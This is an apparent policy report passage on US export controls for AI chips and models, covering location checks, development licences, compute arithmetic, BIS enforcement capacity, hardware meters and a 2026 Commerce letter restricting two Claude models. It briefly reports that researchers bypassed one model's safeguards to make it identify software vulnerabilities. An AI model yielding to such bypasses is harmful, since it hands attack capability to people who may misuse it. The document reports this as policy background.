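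The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there never leave the country. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A Chinese customer that loses its chips in Malaysia could therefore look for replacements in Texas, though American officials could inspect a data centre there without another government's permission.

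### Location checks built into chips

Some members of Congress want chips to report where they are. One way to do this uses the time a message takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the server can work out the greatest possible distance:

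maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay an answer but can't make it travel faster than light. A slow answer is less informative because the chip might be far away or the network might be congested. A chip that doesn't answer might be in China, broken or in storage.

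| Event | Customs record | Would a location check reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A chip goes from Malaysia to China | Yes, unless someone hides or misdescribes it | Probably, or the chip would stop answering |
| A Malaysian operator sells a chip to a company nearby | None | No |
| A Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia | None | No |

Location checks would therefore help most with smuggling across borders, where investigators already have some evidence. BIS could learn within days that a group of chips had disappeared from Johor, instead of waiting a year for researchers to infer it from trade statistics. BIS would still need the operator's records to detect a new owner or a remote customer. Checks would also not work on the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China unless Nvidia could add the function through software and the owners installed it.

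The main bill on the subject is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced in May 2025. The original version would require location checks on controlled chips before export, starting 180 days after it became law, and require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. The November 2026 rule did not include such a requirement. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed location software, but installing it was optional for customers. Compulsory checks could also put off lawful buyers. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained tracking functions or a "backdoor", which the company denied.

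## What a licence to develop controls, compared with a ban on sales

Governments that want some control over advanced AI have concentrated on chips because data, algorithms and trained models are harder to keep track of. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed technical controls, gives three reasons from earlier research for focusing on chips. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can withhold chips through export controls. Officials can also count how many calculations a group of chips can perform, which is a rough guide to the models its owner could train.

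A fourth reason is that few companies make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging used for AI chips. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A government with influence over these companies can find out about nearly every new AI chip before anyone uses it.

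All four reasons concern finished chips in data centres, but a licence to develop a chip mostly covers prototypes, design files and what engineers know.

### Prototypes, design files and knowledge

Prototypes come from the same few foundries as commercial chips and are as easy to count and withhold, but they are harder to detect. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. A laboratory running 200 prototypes at 1.4 kilowatts each would draw 280 kilowatts, less than 3 per cent of that threshold, and would look like any other office. BIS therefore depends on the company to report where its prototypes are.

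A government can withhold a design file only until someone makes an unlicensed copy. Copying is free and leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Counting files is pointless, because one file can contain a whole chip's layout while a thousand others contain nothing secret.

The small number of chip makers still gives some protection. Someone who stole the H100's layout would need a factory to make the chip. TSMC could not lawfully make it for a Chinese customer without a licence, and a Chinese foundry would need a new layout, because engineers draw a layout for one manufacturing process. But the thief could use the ideas in the design, such as how the chip moves data between its memory and its calculating units.

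Knowledge is even harder to control. A company can decide what to show an engineer, but what the engineer has learned can't be traced by serial number or electricity use, and any chip designer in the world could hire that person.

### Three instruments compared

The table compares a ban on sales (in US practice, a presumption of denial), a development authorisation like Nvidia's from September 2022, and a conditional sales licence like those for the H200. The development column uses a hypothetical figure of 200 prototypes.

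| | Ban on sales | Development authorisation | Conditional sales licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moves | No new chips, at least lawfully | Samples, design files and test results | Finished chips |
| Who keeps custody | The seller, or buyers in permitted countries | The chip designer and its approved partners | The Chinese customer |
| Computing power that leaves control | None lawfully, though smuggling continues | None if everyone obeys the licence; about 3.2 million TPP if someone diverts all 200 prototypes | About 13.9 billion TPP for 879,000 chips |
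| What the government learns | Little, because few companies apply | Which chip is in development, where, and with which partners | Buyers, quantities, test results and declared remote users |
| How it can withdraw permission | It has given none | Revoke the licence or let it expire, and have samples returned if the terms allow | Revoke the licence for chips not yet delivered |
| What it cannot recall | Chips sold before the ban | Knowledge and copied files | Delivered chips, and models trained on them |

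The biggest practical difference is who holds the chips. If BIS revoked a development licence, the samples would mostly be with the designer's own staff, and the designer would have good reason to obey because BIS decides on its other licences too. A Chinese cloud company that has paid for its chips has much less reason to send them back.

BIS can also ban a chip's sale while licensing its development, as it did for the H100. Refusing to allow development as well would have given the government slightly more control over the chip, but it would have disrupted an American company's work on it.

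### How much computing power is at stake

The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the totals in the table are:

200 × 15,832 = 3,166,400

879,000 × 15,832 = 13,916,328,000

The total for the chips BIS approved for China is about 4,400 times the total for the prototypes. This assumes that every prototype runs at the finished chip's full speed, although early samples often have faults and run more slowly. It also assumes that each of the roughly 879,000 chips approved by May 2026 is as fast as an H100 and reaches its buyer, but few of them reached buyers. Counting only the roughly 80,000 H200s that Nvidia may have sold to China in the quarter to October 2026 gives about 1.3 billion TPP, still 400 times the total for the prototypes.

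BIS's rules suggest that 200 prototypes are a minor risk as a source of computing power. Its November 2026 rule on remote use set the threshold for a "significant" amount at 12 million TPP, nearly four times the prototypes' combined total. If someone stole all 200 and ran them continuously, they would need about 19 months to train a model like DeepSeek's V3, compared with five months on 758 H100s, which together roughly match the threshold.

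This holds only while the number of prototypes is small. Two thousand prototypes would have a combined TPP of about 32 million, well above the threshold, so a development licence that doesn't limit their number could let a useful cluster into China, nominally for testing.

### Why design knowledge escapes the measure

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate, so a design file has no TPP. Any effect of leaked knowledge comes later, through the chips someone else makes with it, and depends on how much better those chips are and how many are made.

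Suppose Huawei makes 500,000 Ascend 910C chips a year, each with a TPP of about 12,000, for a total of 6 billion TPP. If leaked knowledge made the chips 1 per cent faster, Huawei's customers would gain 60 million TPP a year, or 19 times the computing power of the 200 prototypes. If Huawei made 3 million chips a year, the gain would be 360 million TPP.

Even so, a leak would have to be serious to match the 13.9 billion TPP of the approved sales. If a leak improved each chip by 10 per cent, a figure used only for illustration, adding that much would take almost four years at 3 million chips a year and 23 years at 500,000.

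Some of the most valuable knowledge would not change a chip's total processing performance (TPP), even in later chips. For example, an engineer who knows how to connect thousands of chips efficiently can help a company train larger models on the chips it already has.

### What BIS can check

BIS is a small agency for the work it does. GAO found that it had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies* (2025), the enforcement division had grown by 76 positions to 247, while Export Administration, which handles licensing, had grown by one to 218.

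The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, in an average of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. That is about 140 applications for each position in Export Administration, though some of its staff do other work and other departments help to review applications.

BIS has requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027, up from a budget of $235 million the year before (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). The money would pay for 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents and 38 specialised engineers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Engineers would be especially useful for development licences, because officials have to judge whether a test in Shenzhen requires the files a company wants to send there.

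BIS officers check compliance abroad by visiting foreign recipients, either before BIS grants a licence or after delivery. BIS completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, and all but 54 took place after delivery.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes few of its post-shipment checks in China. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) lists 174 in China and Hong Kong for fiscal year 2024, when American companies made nearly 1.8 million exports there. That is about one check per 10,000 exports, but the ratio makes enforcement look weaker than it is, because most exports need no licence and BIS chooses to check shipments it considers risky.

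The auditors' findings about follow-up are more worrying. Of 642 checks for fiscal years 2020 to 2024, 99 were still open in BIS's records, and BIS had never carried out 23 of those. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, a Chinese party had an unsatisfactory result but BIS had not added it to the watch list that officials use to screen later licence applications. BIS's managers learned of the overdue checks only from the auditors, and the agency agreed to improve its supervision.

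A development licence for 200 prototypes would be fairly easy to check with this system. If China allowed the visit, an officer could count the boards at the laboratory and compare their serial numbers with the company's records in a day. If buyers put 879,000 chips into data centres holding 10,000 each, BIS would need 88 visits to see every site once, about half as many as all the post-shipment checks it made in China and Hong Kong in 2024. The officers would know that the chips were there, but not who was using them remotely.

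Visits are much less useful for design technology, for which BIS has to rely mostly on the company's own records.

The government can also punish violations afterwards. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in South-East Asia. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems agreed to a $95 million penalty for exporting chip-design software and hardware to Chinese organisations on the Entity List. BIS said these organisations were critical to modernising China's nuclear weapons. The penalty may deter other companies, but it can't undo any design work the recipients did with the software.

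More staff will help only if senior officials want the rules enforced. In a letter described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, accused the Commerce Department of failing to restrict Megaspeed despite months of warnings from the Treasury, State and Defense departments. She also cited reports that Commerce suspended its investigation of the company after Nvidia's general counsel contacted officials. Cantwell is a political opponent of the administration, but if the reports are right, a shortage of inspectors was not the problem in that case.

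### Does permitting development cost much control?

Nvidia's warnings in August 2022 amounted to an argument for an exception, on the grounds that permission to develop a chip protects an American company and gives up very little.

The argument is convincing with regard to computing power. A few hundred samples add almost nothing to China's total. A delay to the H100 would mainly have hurt buyers elsewhere, since Nvidia could not sell the chip in China without a licence anyway.

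The argument gets weaker the longer the permission lasts. A company in the middle of a project can't quickly replace its engineers and partners, but it can plan the next project differently, as Nvidia did when it moved some of its testing. The engineers who stay also keep learning. A permission for one named chip, like Nvidia's, is therefore a smaller concession than one covering all future designs.

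Critics of foreign laboratories worry about losing knowledge, which was the concern of Senators Banks and Warren over Shanghai, and also about losing chip samples. Samples are the smaller problem. A competitor could cut one open and study its circuits, but it could do the same with a finished chip after the launch, and Chinese buyers have obtained restricted chips through smugglers. A leaked prototype would give a competitor a head start of perhaps a few months, whereas leaked design files would give it something no customer can buy.

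BIS could permit companies to share samples of a chip but limit the sharing of its design files. Technicians in Shenzhen can test whether a server board works with a new chip without seeing the chip's layout. Verification engineers need to read the design, so a company would have to do that work elsewhere or get a separate licence for it. This would preserve much of the benefit to manufacturing partners while protecting the design files, which nobody can recall once they are shared. However, BIS would have to trust the company to keep board testing separate from verification.

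### Checks built into hardware

Some researchers think the choice of licence matters less than whether anyone can verify what happens to a chip afterwards. Ansari argues that export controls depend on officials being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted companies from getting the same computing power through the cloud, and that the controls do not themselves give officials these abilities.

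Some tools for monitoring how chips are used already exist. Cloud companies keep billing records of how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from its power and network use, but researchers have not systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work.

Officials would learn more from a meter inside each chip that counted its calculations. One proposal would put 10,000 security blocks on a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would have fewer than 400 million transistors, under 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. But nobody has built a working version. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years to reach wide use, so a project that started at the end of 2026 would reach wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Officials could use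 the H100's existing counters sooner, but Ansari considers them weak against a determined owner, who can reach them through the chip's firmware.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three parts: preventing misuse at monitored sites, getting every new chip into such a site, and finding the chips that are already elsewhere. They expect the last part to fail first as the computing power needed to build dangerous models falls. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located the data centres that hold only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million.

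This is a good reason to control chips before they are sold, as licences do. Koopmanschap and Barten's own solution for new chips includes a presumption of denial for transfers outside the monitored system. Governments could also require meters or location checks as licence conditions, and inspectors can see from a licence where a chip is supposed to be. Technical checks would therefore make conditional sales licences much more reliable, but would not replace them.

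Hardware checks would add less to a development licence than to controls on sales. Engineers testing a prototype usually need to change its firmware and read its internal signals, and that access would probably let them disable a usage meter. A location check might confirm that a board was still near its laboratory in Shenzhen, but no hardware check can detect an engineer sharing technical knowledge with a former colleague.

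### The June 2026 letter on AI models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the same three legal categories to AI models. The American AI company Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June: Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an is-informed letter requiring a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either version. The requirement covered every foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

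Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government had acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to the concerns.

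On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June he wrote in a letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

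The exemption for Anthropic's own employees is the closest parallel to Nvidia's permission of September 2022. Both original letters were broad enough to stop a company's foreign staff from working on its own product, so officials had to make an exception. They did so within a week for Nvidia and after two weeks for Anthropic. The exemption for the named organisations was more like validated end-user status, because it concerned customers rather than development.

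The parallel is weakest on custody. Anthropic's customers send requests to a model on servers and receive only its answers. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", and removing one from the list could have ended its access that day. BIS can't switch off an H200 in a Chinese data centre. A customer removed from the list would keep the answers it had already received, which a competitor could use to train its own model, a technique called distillation. Access to a model also has no equivalent of TPP, so officials can't set a quantity limit as they can for chips.

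The legal basis was also much less secure. A chip is an object that someone ships, but it is doubtful whether answering a user's question exports the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering probably does not "release" the technology, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Commerce could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities. But the essay points out that BIS excludes object code from its definition of a deemed export, even though people can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort.

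Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that treating access as a deemed export likens it to sharing controlled technical knowledge. The comparison fits most users poorly. A Chinese engineer who reads the H100's layout learns how the chip works, but someone who asks Fable to correct a program learns almost nothing about how Fable works.

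Nvidia's letter covered China and Russia, while Anthropic's covered foreigners everywhere. Lutnick nevertheless relied partly on section 744.22 of the EAR, which concerns military-intelligence users and uses in particular countries. The legal journal Just Security called the letter's breadth "unprecedented". BIS was more cautious in its November rule on the remote use of chips, which did not treat access itself as an export.

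No court has decided whether access to a model can count as an export. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The Commerce Department could therefore try the same approach again with another model, and the company that received the letter would have no ruling to rely on.
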